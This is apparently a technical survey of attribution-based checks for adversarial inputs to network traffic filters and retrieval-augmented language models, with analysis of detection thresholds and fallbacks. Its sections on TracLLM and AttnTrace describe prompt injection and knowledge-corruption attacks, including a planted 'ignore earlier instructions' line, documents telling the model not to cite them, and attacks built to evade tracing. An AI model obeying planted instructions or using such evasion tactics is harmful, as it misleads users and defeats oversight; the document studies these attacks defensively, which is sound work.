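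Sorting by predicted class is also a sensible precaution for traffic filters. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) measured how much attributions shift after small changes to connections from internet-connected devices. For all three tree-based models it tested, the size of the attributions shifted more for malicious traffic than for harmless traffic. A single threshold could therefore produce very different false positive rates for the two.

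### The 2025 fingerprint study

Sharma and colleagues used a single autoencoder for their check on internet-connected devices. Their data came from CIC-IoT2023, a collection of traffic from 105 real devices subjected to 33 kinds of network attack. They merged 15 of its files, reduced the labels to harmless and malicious, and trained a neural network as the filter. They then used SHAP to compute 39 attributions for each connection, and they call this set the connection's fingerprint.

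The autoencoder rebuilds a fingerprint $z$ as $\hat z$, and the check flags the connection if the error exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\sum_{j}(z_j-\hat z_j)^2>\tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ is 0.02, the 99th percentile of errors on clean validation data. For example, with two features, a fingerprint of (0.30, 0.10) rebuilt as (0.25, 0.12) has an error of 0.0029 and passes. A fingerprint of (0.10, 0.45) rebuilt as (0.22, 0.30) has an error of 0.037, so the check flags it.

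For each of three attacks, the researchers tested the check on 10,000 clean and 10,000 altered connections, alongside a baseline they call an adversarially trained model.

| Attack | Accuracy, SHAP check | Accuracy, baseline | Missed, SHAP check | Missed, baseline | AUC, SHAP check | AUC, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.9952 | 0.9356 | 0.0052 | 0.1023 | 0.9987 | 0.9898 |
| PGD | 0.9978 | 0.9472 | 0 | 0.0790 | 0.9993 | 0.9947 |
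| DeepFool | 0.9930 | 0.8192 | 0.0096 | 0.3351 | 0.9986 | 0.9691 |

The SHAP check also flagged fewer clean connections than the baseline, 45 of the 10,000 compared with 265. Under DeepFool, it missed 96 altered connections, compared with 3,351 for the baseline. These are excellent figures, but their value as evidence depends largely on what the baseline was.

Sharma and colleagues describe the baseline inconsistently. They write that it learned from FGSM examples, but also that both detectors are autoencoders trained only on clean data. Adversarial training normally means training a classifier on altered examples with their correct labels, so that it resists the changes. If the baseline was instead an autoencoder that learned to rebuild FGSM examples, it would have learned to pass the inputs it was supposed to flag.

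The threshold explains part of the difference under DeepFool. The baseline's AUC of 0.9691 means it nearly always scored an altered connection above a clean one, so a lower threshold would have caught many of the connections it missed. The SHAP check was still clearly the better detector in this test, because lowering the threshold would have added to the baseline's false alarms, and it already had about six times as many as the SHAP check.

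That still doesn't show that attributions were the reason. The paper reports no comparison with a fair baseline, which would be an autoencoder of the same size, trained on the 39 original features of the same clean connections, with its threshold set to give the same false positive rate. Any advantage over that baseline would have to come from the attributions.

Several other details make the results hard to interpret:

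- The paper gives no figure for the largest change the attacks could make, so a reader can't judge how subtle they were. It also describes no step to keep the altered records valid, and simple protocol rules might have caught some of them.
- Its "attack success rate" is the share of altered connections that the detector missed. It doesn't report how many of them fooled the filter, whereas Fidel and colleagues and Ko and Lim kept only successful attacks.
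- According to its formula, the autoencoder learned from the fingerprints of malicious connections only. If the clean test connections were malicious too, the false positive rate of 0.45% doesn't apply to harmless traffic. A working check would have to pass harmless traffic while flagging malicious connections disguised as harmless.
- Its list of average SHAP values is identical for FGSM and DeepFool on all 39 features. The two attacks work differently and produced different detection rates, so one set of values is probably a copying error.

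The list suggests that the altered connections were easy to spot. The time between packets ranked 33rd of the 39 features on clean traffic, 2nd under FGSM and 4th under PGD. With a shift that large, a much simpler check might have caught them.

All three attacks target only the filter. The paper's plans for future work mention new and evolving threats, but not an attacker who tries to produce a normal fingerprint.

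### How a detector's settings can inflate its results

A detector can look better than it is even without a weak baseline. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) retested AmI, a 2018 detector of altered inputs to face recognition models. AmI strengthens neurons linked to features that people recognise, such as eyes and noses, weakens the rest, and flags the photograph if the predicted identity changes.

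With AmI's default settings, Ma and Ye caught 19% and 40% of altered photographs in two versions of one attack, while the original paper reported 97% and 98%. They could match the reported figures exactly by changing the setting that controls how much AmI strengthens the neurons. Different attacks needed different values, from 8 to 19, compared with a default of 60. A defender doesn't know which attack is coming, so they can't choose the right value for it.

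The original test also contained only altered photographs, a serious omission because it made false alarms impossible to measure. In Ma and Ye's own results, with the setting at 5, AmI caught all 1,320 photographs that had fooled the classifier in a C&W attack. It also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 altered photographs that the classifier had still labelled correctly. These were failed attacks rather than untouched photographs, but a detector that flags nearly everything would produce the same pattern.

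### Attribution drift in tree models

Many traffic filters use decision trees, which have no useful gradients. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, studied how attacks on such models change their feature attributions. They used random forests, which average the outputs of many trees, and XGBoost, which sums them. One of their four datasets covers phishing web addresses, and the other three, including UNSW-NB15, cover network traffic. The attacks could change each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

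On the phishing data, XGBoost classified 98.1% of unaltered addresses correctly. Averaged over all sizes of change, its accuracy was 98.0% under the ZOO attack but only 36.2% under Square Attack. ZOO estimates a gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the output responds, but a tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. The estimate is therefore usually zero, and the resulting change to the input is close to random noise. A team that tested only with ZOO would wrongly conclude that XGBoost was robust.

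ZOO hardly changed the labels but moved the SHAP values a good deal. A model with two small trees shows how this can happen. The first tree adds 0.2 to the output when feature A is above 1, and the second subtracts 0.2 when feature B is above 1. If both features rise from 0.9 to 1.1, the output stays the same, but A's attribution rises by 0.2 and B's falls by 0.2.

Rajhans and Khawarey summarise this movement with an explainability stability index. If $\bar D(\varepsilon)$ is the average movement of the attributions for changes of size $\varepsilon$, the index is

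$$\text{ESI}=1-\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon$$

The index is 0.5 if the attributions move in proportion to the size of the change, and it approaches zero if they jump almost at once and then move no further. Under ZOO, XGBoost scored between 0.056 and 0.159 on the four datasets, and the random forests scored between 0.140 and 0.287.

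The lowest score, 0.056, was XGBoost's on the encrypted-traffic dataset HIKARI-2021. The researchers tested ten evenly spaced sizes of change, starting from zero, and the calculation gives 1/18, or 0.056, if the attributions shift fully at the first nonzero size. So a change of 0.033 standard deviations per feature shifted XGBoost's attributions about as far, on average, as a change nine times larger.

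The index doesn't measure how far attributions move, because doubling the movement at every size leaves the score unchanged. Under Square Attack on HIKARI-2021, XGBoost's attributions moved roughly ten times as far as the random forest's, yet XGBoost got the better score, 0.176 compared with 0.093. The factor of ten is hard to interpret because the software measured XGBoost's attributions in log-odds and the random forest's in probabilities. The ranking of the two models also varied between repeated runs on three of the four datasets.

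Based on these results, a check on a tree model might detect an attack that failed to change the label, which could be a useful warning. But ZOO's changes to XGBoost were close to random noise, so ordinary variation in traffic might move the attributions just as much and set off false alarms. Rajhans and Khawarey did not build a detector or compare the attacks with random changes of the same size, a comparison a developer would need before choosing a threshold.

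The study covers a wider range of attacks than the study of the detector for connected devices, including FGSM and PGD attacks on a neural network and attacks that use only the model's scores or labels. None of the attacks was designed to control the attributions. The researchers also changed every feature independently, which can produce impossible records, such as one with a byte count too small for its number of packets. Some of the movement may therefore come from traffic that no attacker could send.

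### Comparing attributions with the original inputs

Altered inputs can leave traces unrelated to the model's reasoning. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) detected altered images from 51 plain statistics, such as the share of fine detail and the density of edges, without running the attacked model. Small classifiers using these statistics were 97.8% to 99.75% accurate on the kind of attack they were trained on, and 86.2% to 99.6% accurate on other kinds. The tests covered FGSM, PGD, C&W and a ready-made collection of altered images. The figures are not directly comparable with ML-LOO's because the test images differed, but they show that a detector can do well against standard image attacks without attributions.

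Altered tabular data can be detectable because its features contradict each other. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, give the example of an attacker who changes a patient's weight in a medical record but not the body mass index, which makes the record inconsistent however small the change. To make harder test cases, they use regression models to adjust the dependent features so that the altered record stays consistent.

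In their evaluation, they looked for anomalies in both the record's values and its SHAP values by comparing each with those of ordinary records that received the same prediction. An altered loan application might look normal among all applications but odd among the approved ones. They tested this on four tree-based models and seven attacks, all by attackers without access to the model's internals.

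The study of connected devices did not run the two tests side by side. A developer can do so with both tests set to the same false positive rate, then count the altered records that only the SHAP test catches. If there are hardly any, the system can skip computing the attributions.

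## Checking whether a language model's answer rests on its sources

A language model's input is text without the fixed columns of a traffic record, so an analyst first has to decide what counts as a feature. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches documents for passages relevant to a question and the model writes its answer from them. Context attribution treats each passage as one feature and estimates how much it contributed to the answer.

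### Removing passages while the answer stays fixed

The analyst removes some passages, gives the model the question and the remaining ones, and reads off the probability that it would write the same answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a question $q$, a set of passages $S$ and an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the value function is therefore

$$v(S)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid q,\,S,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

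Many methods use the logarithm of this number, because the probability of any long answer is tiny.

Leave-one-out needs one run of the model for each passage, plus one with all of them. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) show how to estimate every leave-one-out score with a number of runs that depends on the acceptable error and not on the length of the prompt. They fade tokens out gradually instead of deleting them, and use gradients to estimate the effect of full deletion. Their guarantee holds only if the joint effects of tokens shrink quickly as the number of tokens grows, and their measurements on the small model Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with this.

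Shapley values take far more computation. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes them with documents as the features and notes that this is feasible only for small numbers of documents. ContextCite reduces the computation by applying LIME to passages instead.

### Two passages with the same fact

Suppose a language model gives an answer a probability of 0.2 with neither of two passages and 0.9 with either or both. Removing just one passage leaves the probability at 0.9, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 0, as if the answer had no support. The Shapley value averages what each passage adds over both orders of adding them. The first passage added raises the probability by 0.7 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.35.

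In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) describe the opposite situation. One passage states that Alice is taller than Bob, another that Bob is taller than Charlie, and the answer is that Alice is taller than Charlie. Suppose the probability of this answer is 0.9 with both passages and 0.2 with only one or neither.

| | Either passage is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, each passage | 0 | 0.7 |
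| Gain from each passage alone | 0.7 | 0 |
| Shapley value, each passage | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Effect of removing both | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Shapley values avoid the false zero, but a duplicate passage can get the same value as a passage that supplies half of an argument. The values also shrink as more copies are added. With ten identical passages, each would get 0.07, so a check that required at least 0.1 would reject all ten, even though the answer would be just as well supported as before.

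Duplicates are common in real documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined benchmark questions about long reports, papers and slides. In 19.5% of the 154 test questions they could assess, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the locations the benchmark listed as evidence. The share was highest for financial reports, at 14 of 26 questions. A language model did the annotation, and two human reviewers who rechecked a sample concluded that it had missed some copies.

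Yuan and colleagues then masked the listed evidence for questions that a model had answered correctly and whose evidence had copies. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 94% of its 32 questions correctly. When they masked every known copy as well, it answered 53% correctly. Across four models, between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the listed evidence was masked, but not when the copies were masked too. The effect is large, though the samples are small, with 25 to 32 questions per model. A system that abstains whenever masking the cited passage doesn't change its answer would wrongly reject many of these answers.

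Removing all the copies together fixes this, giving 0.7 in the example above. Masking only the automatically detected copies achieved 78% of the effect of masking every annotated copy. Liaw and colleagues' faster method doesn't help, because it estimates the same leave-one-out scores and a true score of zero remains zero.

### Influence, entailment and truth

A passage influences an answer if removing it, alone or with others, makes the answer less likely. It entails the answer if anyone who accepted the passage would also have to accept the answer. An answer can be false even if a passage both influences and entails it. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) call methods that measure influence contributive attribution and methods that measure entailment corroborative attribution.

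Wang, Zou and colleagues give an example with two passages about the release date of the second season of the television series *Andor*. One is a news item that gives the date, and the other is a planted instruction to ignore earlier instructions and output the same date. Either passage alone is enough to produce the answer, so with the probabilities above each gets a Shapley value of 0.35. If the news item were missing, the instruction would get the full 0.7. The answer would still be correct, but it would rest only on a passage that contains no evidence for it.

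A source that supports the answer can also get a low score. Trinh and colleagues describe a documentation page that correctly says a command works in an older version of a programming library. If the model learned this in training, removing the page hardly changes the answer, so the page scores low even though a reader would need it to verify the claim.

| Passage | Influences the answer? | Entails the answer? | Is the answer true? |
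|---|---|---|---|
| News item with the release date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planted order to output that date | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation of a fact learned in training | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo" | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row comes from *Context or Knowledge* (2026), a study of how models report the origin of their answers. In the study, a model read the sentence and answered "Tokyo". Similarly, in 2024, Google's AI search summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the retrieved text included a joke from Reddit. An influence test would correctly trace the advice to the joke, and an entailment test would correctly show that the joke supports the advice.

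### What the model already knows

In a July 2026 study, Trinh and colleagues measured how prior knowledge affects four attribution methods. They fine-tuned a copy of each of three open language models on cybersecurity documents. On multiple-choice questions answered without any passages, fine-tuning raised one model's accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% and another's from 53.8% to 96.8%, so the copies had clearly learned the material.

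They then built a test set of 1,987 questions, each with six relevant passages, three from the fine-tuning documents and three from a collection that the models had not seen during fine-tuning. GPT-4o smoothed the six into one continuous document, and the researchers kept track of where each part came from. In their view, a good method should rank the passages the same way before and after fine-tuning and identify which passages the model had already learned.

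None of the methods was designed for the second task, so the researchers added rules that turn scores into labels. For TokenShapley and AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out, they set negative scores to zero and divided the rest by their total. With $k$ passages, a passage counts as a source that the model drew on in the prompt if

$$\frac{\max(s_i,0)}{\sum_j\max(s_j,0)}\ge\frac1k$$

where $s_i$ is the score of passage $i$. The rule labels the other passages as already learned. With six passages, the threshold is 16.7%. Scores of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0 and 0 give shares of 60%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 0 and 0, so the first two pass.

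This rule would make a poor test of support. Dividing every score by 100 leaves the shares unchanged, so at least one passage passes whenever any passage has a positive score, however small. An answer that depends on its sources almost not at all would look supported. In the duplicate example, leave-one-out gives no positive scores, so the rule would classify both passages as already learned by the model.

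For ContextCite and TracLLM, the researchers divided each passage's score by the highest score to get a fraction $r$, then compared it with $p_0$, a measure of how well the model recovered the answer without any passages. A passage with a positive score counts as a source in the prompt if $r\ge p_0(1-r)$. When the model recovers the answer perfectly on its own ($p_0=1$), a passage needs at least half the top score. This rule has the same flaw, because the top passage always qualifies if its score is positive.

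The first results column below combines how much of the accuracy gained from the passages remains when the model is given only the top-ranked passage, and how much is lost when that passage is removed. The second measures how well the passage rankings before and after fine-tuning agree. The ideal score in both columns is 1, and the ranges cover the three models.

| Method | Quality of the top passage | Agreement of rankings |
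|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.20–0.38 | 0.39–0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.16–0.30 | 0.42–0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.20–0.41 | 0.34–0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.46–0.62 | 0.34–0.37 |

TracLLM was best at finding a useful passage, but its rankings changed the most. Every method performed close to chance at telling learned passages from new ones. TokenShapley did best, scoring 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5.

The quality scores may depend on very few questions. On one model, every underlying figure for three of the methods is a multiple of one-eighth, as one would expect if the passages had raised the total by only eight correct answers. A change of ranking may also be correct, because a method that measures influence should give a passage a lower score if the model no longer needs it. All six passages are relevant to the question, so a model could have used any of them, whatever their origin.

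A low attribution score can't show that an answer lacks support. Running the model once without any passages makes the score easier to interpret. If the answer's probability is 0.88 without them and 0.90 with them, the passages share only 0.02 of influence, and a reviewer should check their content instead.

### TokenShapley and matching single words

One sentence of an answer can combine a name, a date and a figure from different passages. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, attribute each token separately:

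1. For every token in the passages, store the token along with a numerical summary of the words before it in its sentence.
2. For a token in the answer, summarise the words before it in the same way and find the stored entries with the most similar summaries.
3. Let those entries vote on what the next token should be.
4. Compute each entry's Shapley value for making the vote come out as the token that the model actually wrote.

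A nearest-neighbour vote is simple enough that its Shapley values can be computed exactly, without sampling. An entry can get a positive value only if its token is identical to the one in the answer. A passage containing "ninety-two" therefore gets no credit for "92" in the answer.

On QuoteSum, a set of questions with marked source passages, TokenShapley picked the right passage for 91–93% of 1,319 examples, depending on the language model. On Verifiability-Granular, which has 197 examples, it was right for 82–85%. It scored 100% at looking up values in a list of random pairs, but plain text search would also score 100%. When choosing five sentences from a Wikipedia page, it had an F1 of 0.417, hardly better than ContextCite's 0.412.

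Xiao and colleagues report accuracy improvements of 11–23% over their own reruns of an earlier method that compares the model's internal signals. The improvement over that method's published figures, which they also list, is only about 2 percentage points on QuoteSum and 7 on Verifiability-Granular.

These Shapley values explain the vote, not the language model's answer. The method finds text that matches the answer, which is closer to checking a citation than to measuring the text's influence on the model. Trinh and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On a set of multi-step questions, removing the text that TokenShapley ranked first reduced one model's log-probability for the answer by 0.88 on their scale, compared with 41.66 for the text that ContextCite ranked first.

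### TracLLM and planted text

TracLLM is for finding the text responsible for an answer already known to be bad. An attacker may have planted an instruction in a document (prompt injection) or added false documents to the collection the system searches (knowledge corruption).

The method narrows the search by scoring groups of passages. To find five passages among 200, it starts with eight groups of 25, keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and repeats. After about six rounds, each remaining group is a single passage. The method scores groups in three ways (leave-one-out, each group alone, and Shapley values from 20 random orders) and keeps each passage's highest score. As the duplicate example shows, a passage can score zero on one measure and highly on another.

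TracLLM also changes the Shapley calculation, averaging only the largest 20% of a group's marginal contributions. In the example with two copies, this would raise each copy's score from 0.35 to 0.7. The scores then no longer sum to the change in probability, but that matters little for finding the passages responsible. In one test with five false documents, the new averaging raised both precision (the share of returned passages that are planted) and recall (the share of planted passages that are returned) from 0.78 to 0.90.

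The next table shows results for five copies of a planted instruction in long documents, and for five false documents among 50 retrieved passages. Each method returned five passages. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) is a successor by an overlapping team.

| Method | Instructions: precision / recall | Seconds | False documents: precision and recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 / 0.13 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
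| Shapley values | 0.68 / 0.55 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 / 0.60 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 / 0.77 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 / 0.81 | 22 | 0.96 | 9 |

Leave-one-out fails because any one of the planted texts can produce the bad answer without the others. For the same reason, testing each passage alone does almost as well as TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time. TracLLM is worth the extra time when planted texts work only in combination. With two instructions that depended on each other, its recall was 0.95, compared with 0.14 for testing each passage alone.

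Removing the passages that TracLLM found also stopped most attacks. With three planted instructions per document, the share of successful attacks fell from 77% to 3%. But TracLLM always returns the number of passages requested, even when the answer is sound, so its precision in this test doesn't measure how often it would raise false alarms in ordinary use.

Wang, Geng and colleagues combined the tracing method AttnTrace with an existing detector of planted instructions. On its own, the detector flagged every clean long document they gave it. When they gave it only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged 6% of clean documents and missed between 0% and 21% of attacks, depending on the type.

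### Planted text written to avoid tracing

Wang, Zou and colleagues tested TracLLM on 13 existing attacks, none designed to evade tracing. Instead of testing attacks that were, they offer a theorem. It covers outputs that appear only when every text in some set is present, and outputs that appear whenever at least one is. In both cases, TracLLM will find every text in the set if it returns at least that many passages. The proof assumes exact Shapley values and a value function that records only whether the output appears, while the working system samples a few orderings of the texts and uses the output's probability. The theorem also doesn't cover an output that needs either one text or a certain pair of others.

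They did test such an attack on a rival method, which asks a language model to cite the passages behind its answer. The attacker added a line to each false document telling the model not to cite that document. Recall fell from 0.88 to 0.50 with GPT-4o on one dataset.

AttnTrace, which underwent a stronger test, uses attention weights, the numbers inside the model that control how much each token draws on earlier ones. When several passages support the same answer, the weights are split among them, so AttnTrace averages the weights over 30 random subsets, each with 40% of the passages. It also scores each passage by the five tokens in it with the highest weights.

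| What the attacker knew | What the attacker sought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters, the other passages and the use of attention weights | A wrong answer with little attention on the planted text | The attack worked in 94–98% of cases, and AttnTrace ranked the planted text first in every successful one |
| That an instruction split across passages is harder to trace | A wrong answer from four separate pieces | AttnTrace found 77–87% of the planted passages when it returned five, and 88–98% when it returned ten |

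The first result is encouraging, and the researchers made the attacker's task easier by tracing with only one of the model's layers. But the attacker minimised average attention over the whole planted text, whereas AttnTrace scores a text by the five tokens that receive the most attention. An attack on that score would be a harder test. In the second result, returning ten passages lowered precision to about 0.45.

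AttnTrace also needs access to the model's internals. For closed models such as GPT-5, it traced the answer with a small open model instead and still found 92% of planted instructions in one test.

Tracing is now used for live defence as well as investigation. *CausalArmor* (2026) protects AI agents by using leave-one-out scores to trigger a defence when an untrusted passage influences the agent more than the user's request does. If two planted passages could each cause the same action on their own, both could score near zero, so such a defence should also test removing similar passages together.

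### Choosing between influence and entailment

An entailment check tests whether a given passage supports each claim in the answer, usually with a second language model. It doesn't need the first model's probabilities, and duplicate passages aren't a problem because it judges each passage separately. The evidence-based checker in *CyberCane* works roughly this way.

Comparing meanings takes less computation but is a weaker check. *Think Before You Attribute* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2025) matches each sentence of an answer to the source sentence with the most similar numerical summary. A claim and its denial share most of their words, so a close match may contradict the claim. Before matching, a classifier predicts whether a sentence needs no reference, one or several. On the two original datasets, it was 64% and 71% accurate, about the same as always guessing "one". After the researchers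 corrected the labels in one dataset by hand, its accuracy there was 96%, compared with 84% for always guessing "one".

Checking for support after the model has answered improves the citations but not the answer. In *MegaMem* (2026), a system for searching very large collections, such a check cut the average number of cited documents from 5.00 to 2.31 and left answer quality unchanged.

*MaxShapley* (2025) combines entailment with Shapley values to divide credit among sources. A language model rates how well each source supports each key point in an answer, and the value of a set of sources is a weighted sum of the best rating for each point. Two sources that fully support a single point get 0.5 each. In the *Andor* example, the news item would get 1 and the planted instruction 0, provided the instruction didn't also distort the ratings. These scores show which sources deserve credit, but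 not which ones the model used to write the answer.

| Failure | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| The model invented a claim | Entailment, against every passage supplied |
| The citation points to the wrong passage | Entailment, against the cited passage |
| A planted instruction steered the answer | Influence, with similar passages removed together |
| The model ignored the passages and answered from memory | Influence, with all passages removed |
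| The source itself is false | Neither; this needs independent evidence |

Using both checks can reveal more than either alone. A passage that strongly influences the answer but supports none of its claims may well be a planted instruction, though it could also be harmless background that helped the model interpret the question. But a planted false document passes both checks, because it leads the model to the answer and supports it.

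## Setting the threshold and choosing a fallback

When a check's score reaches a set threshold, the system stops relying on the main model and uses a fallback. The best threshold depends on how rare bad inputs are and how well the fallback handles the cases it receives.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a traffic filter handles a million connections, of which 1,000 are attacks altered to fool it. A check with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 800 of the attacks. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 ordinary connections, so only about 7% of its flags are right. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs are bad, the share of flags that are right is

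$$\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The table applies this formula to the same million connections. The last row uses the rates that Sharma and colleagues reported for their SHAP check under FGSM.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Ordinary connections flagged | Flags that are right |
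|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| 99.5% | 0.45% | 995 | 4,496 | 18% |

Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its value increases the share of flags that are correct sixfold, while perfect detection barely increases it. In Sharma and colleagues' test, more than 99% of the flags were correct, but half of the connections in that test were altered.

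Precision can also be low when bad cases are much more common. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) tested detectors on 209 trading days, including 10 on which regulators had identified manipulation. An autoencoder caught all 10 but raised 41 alerts, so 24% were right. The true figure could be higher, because some of the other days may include undiscovered manipulation. The autoencoder flagged about 16% of the days not on the regulators' list. At the same rates, if only one day in a thousand involved manipulation, fewer than 1% of its alerts would be right. SHAP explained the alerts but played no part in raising them.

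Most of the cases sent to the fallback are therefore ordinary. If it stops all 800 flagged attacks but mistakes 10% of the flagged ordinary connections for attacks, it makes 999 errors. A fixed rule that blocks every flagged connection would be wrong 93% of the time.

### The error of the whole system

Let $q$ be the share of cases that the check flags, $e_{\text{acc}}$ the main model's error rate on the accepted cases, and $e_{\text{fb}}$ the fallback's error rate on the flagged ones. The error rate of the whole system is

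$$E=(1-q)\,e_{\text{acc}}+q\,e_{\text{fb}}$$

Suppose the check flags 5% of cases, and the main model is wrong on 20% of those and on 2% of cases overall. Its errors are then split evenly, with flagged and accepted cases each contributing 1 percentage point to the overall error rate. A fallback that is wrong on 10% of the flagged cases contributes 0.5 points instead, which lowers the overall rate to 1.5%. A fallback that is wrong on 30% of them contributes 1.5 points, which raises the overall rate to 2.5%, worse than having no check. The fallback reduces errors only if its error rate on the flagged cases is below 20%, the main model's own rate on those cases.

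To measure $e_{\text{fb}}$, a developer has to run the fallback on the cases that the check flags. The fallback's error rate on ordinary test data could be lower, because flagged cases may be harder for every model.

Comparing averages can also lead the developer to set the threshold too low. Suppose the developer lowers it to flag another 5% of cases, on which the main model's error rate is 8%. The main model's average error rate on all flagged cases is now 14%, so a fallback with a 10% error rate still looks better. But the fallback does worse than the main model on the newly flagged cases, so the total error rises from 1.5% to 1.6%. The developer should stop lowering the threshold when the main model and the fallback have equal error rates on the cases just above it.

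Reviews also cost money. If an error costs $C_e$ and using the fallback costs $C_r$, flagging a case pays when the main model's chance of error, $p$, satisfies

$$p>e_{\text{fb}}+\frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If the fallback has an error rate of 10% and a review costs a twentieth as much as an error, switching to the fallback is worthwhile only when the main model's chance of error exceeds 15%. An attribution score is not a probability, so the developer needs labelled cases to find the score that corresponds to 15%. The developer can sort these cases by score, divide them into bands and measure both models' errors in each band.

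If 1,000 of a million connections are attacks, missing all of them adds only 0.1 percentage points to the total error, so a developer who minimised the total could end up with a filter that catches none of them. It is better to compute the total separately for ordinary inputs and for attacks, and to give each kind of error its own weight.

Sometimes the number of available reviewers determines the threshold. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, suggest choosing a rejection rate that matches how many decisions the users can make. If reviewers can handle 500 of every 100,000 cases, the threshold is the 99.5th percentile of recent scores. This works only while the distribution of scores stays the same. In the *Antares-Smaug* test, the false positive rate rose from 5% to 14% on unfamiliar material, which would have nearly tripled the reviewers' queue.

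Calibration adjusts confidence scores to match observed accuracy, but Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* why it is not enough to correct ranking errors. If the adjustment keeps the scores in the same order, the check ranks the same cases as the most suspicious 5%, and the system makes the same mistakes.

### Giving no answer

A model with a reject option may decline to answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to 1970 and distinguishes two reasons for rejecting a case. Ambiguity rejection covers cases where the model can't recover the right answer from the features, for example because two classes overlap. Novelty rejection covers cases unlike the training data. An unusual attribution can result from either problem, so a developer can't tell from the flag alone whether to collect more features or more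 training examples.

A reject option trades coverage, the share of cases that get an answer, for accuracy on those cases. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a combined measure, the share of cases in which the system accepts a correct prediction or rejects a wrong one. In the worked example, the system scores 98% on this measure without the check and 95% with it, because four-fifths of the flagged predictions were correct. Yet with the better fallback, the check cuts the system's error rate from 2% to 1.5%. The combined measure treats every needless rejection as a failure, even if the fallback then gives the right answer.

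Kronenberger and Haselhoff (2020), in *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models*, rejected predictions that disagreed with their explanations. A neural network classified German traffic signs and also predicted each sign's visible attributes, such as its colours, shape, numbers and symbols. These attributes, rather than feature attributions, served as the explanation. The researchers listed the attributes each of the 43 classes requires, and the system accepted a prediction only if the predicted attributes pointed to that class and no other. In one example, the system rejected a predicted speed limit of 80 because the network had recognised only the 0. In another, it rejected a prediction because the network had recognised both a bicycle and the symbol for a bumpy road, which belong to different signs.

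They tried several ways of connecting the class to the attributes, and the table shows three of them. The last column is derived from the other figures and gives the error rate a fallback would have to beat.

| Design | Accuracy on all signs | Rejected | Accuracy on accepted signs | Error on rejected signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class and attributes predicted independently | 92.34% | 15.05% | 98.14% | 40% |
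| Attributes predicted using the class | 92.03% | 10.15% | 95.29% | 37% |
| Class predicted using the attributes | 98.04% | 11.72% | 99.35% | 12% |

The paper highlights a gain of almost 6 percentage points, which comes from the first design. Without a fallback, that design answers 83% of all signs correctly, gets 2% wrong and leaves 15% unanswered, and a car still has to do something at those signs. The third design reaches almost the same accuracy without rejecting anything. It was therefore better to give the classifier the attributes than to compare them with its answer afterwards. Adding rejection to the third design helps less, because 88% of the predictions it rejects are correct.

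Kronenberger and Haselhoff suggest that their method could catch graffiti and other changes to real signs, but they did not test any attacks. If an attacker made the network recognise the wrong attributes as well as the wrong class, the explanation would still be consistent.

REX, a system by Stradiotti and colleagues, uses feature attributions to withhold predictions whose explanations are poor. It computes the attributions with Kernel SHAP, then measures their stability and their faithfulness, meaning how well they reflect what drives the model. A second model, trained on explanations labelled good or bad, uses the attributions and these measurements to score each explanation. If the score is below a threshold, the user gets neither the prediction nor the explanation.

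On five datasets, REX separated good explanations from bad ones with AUCs between 0.67 and 0.99. A detector that flags attributions unlike those in the training set, similar to an autoencoder check, did much worse on most of the datasets. It scored 0.58 against REX's 0.67 on the breast-cancer dataset, 0.57 against 0.77 on the sleep dataset, and 0.68 against 0.94 on the income dataset. So an unusual attribution was only a weak sign of a bad explanation, and labelled examples helped considerably.

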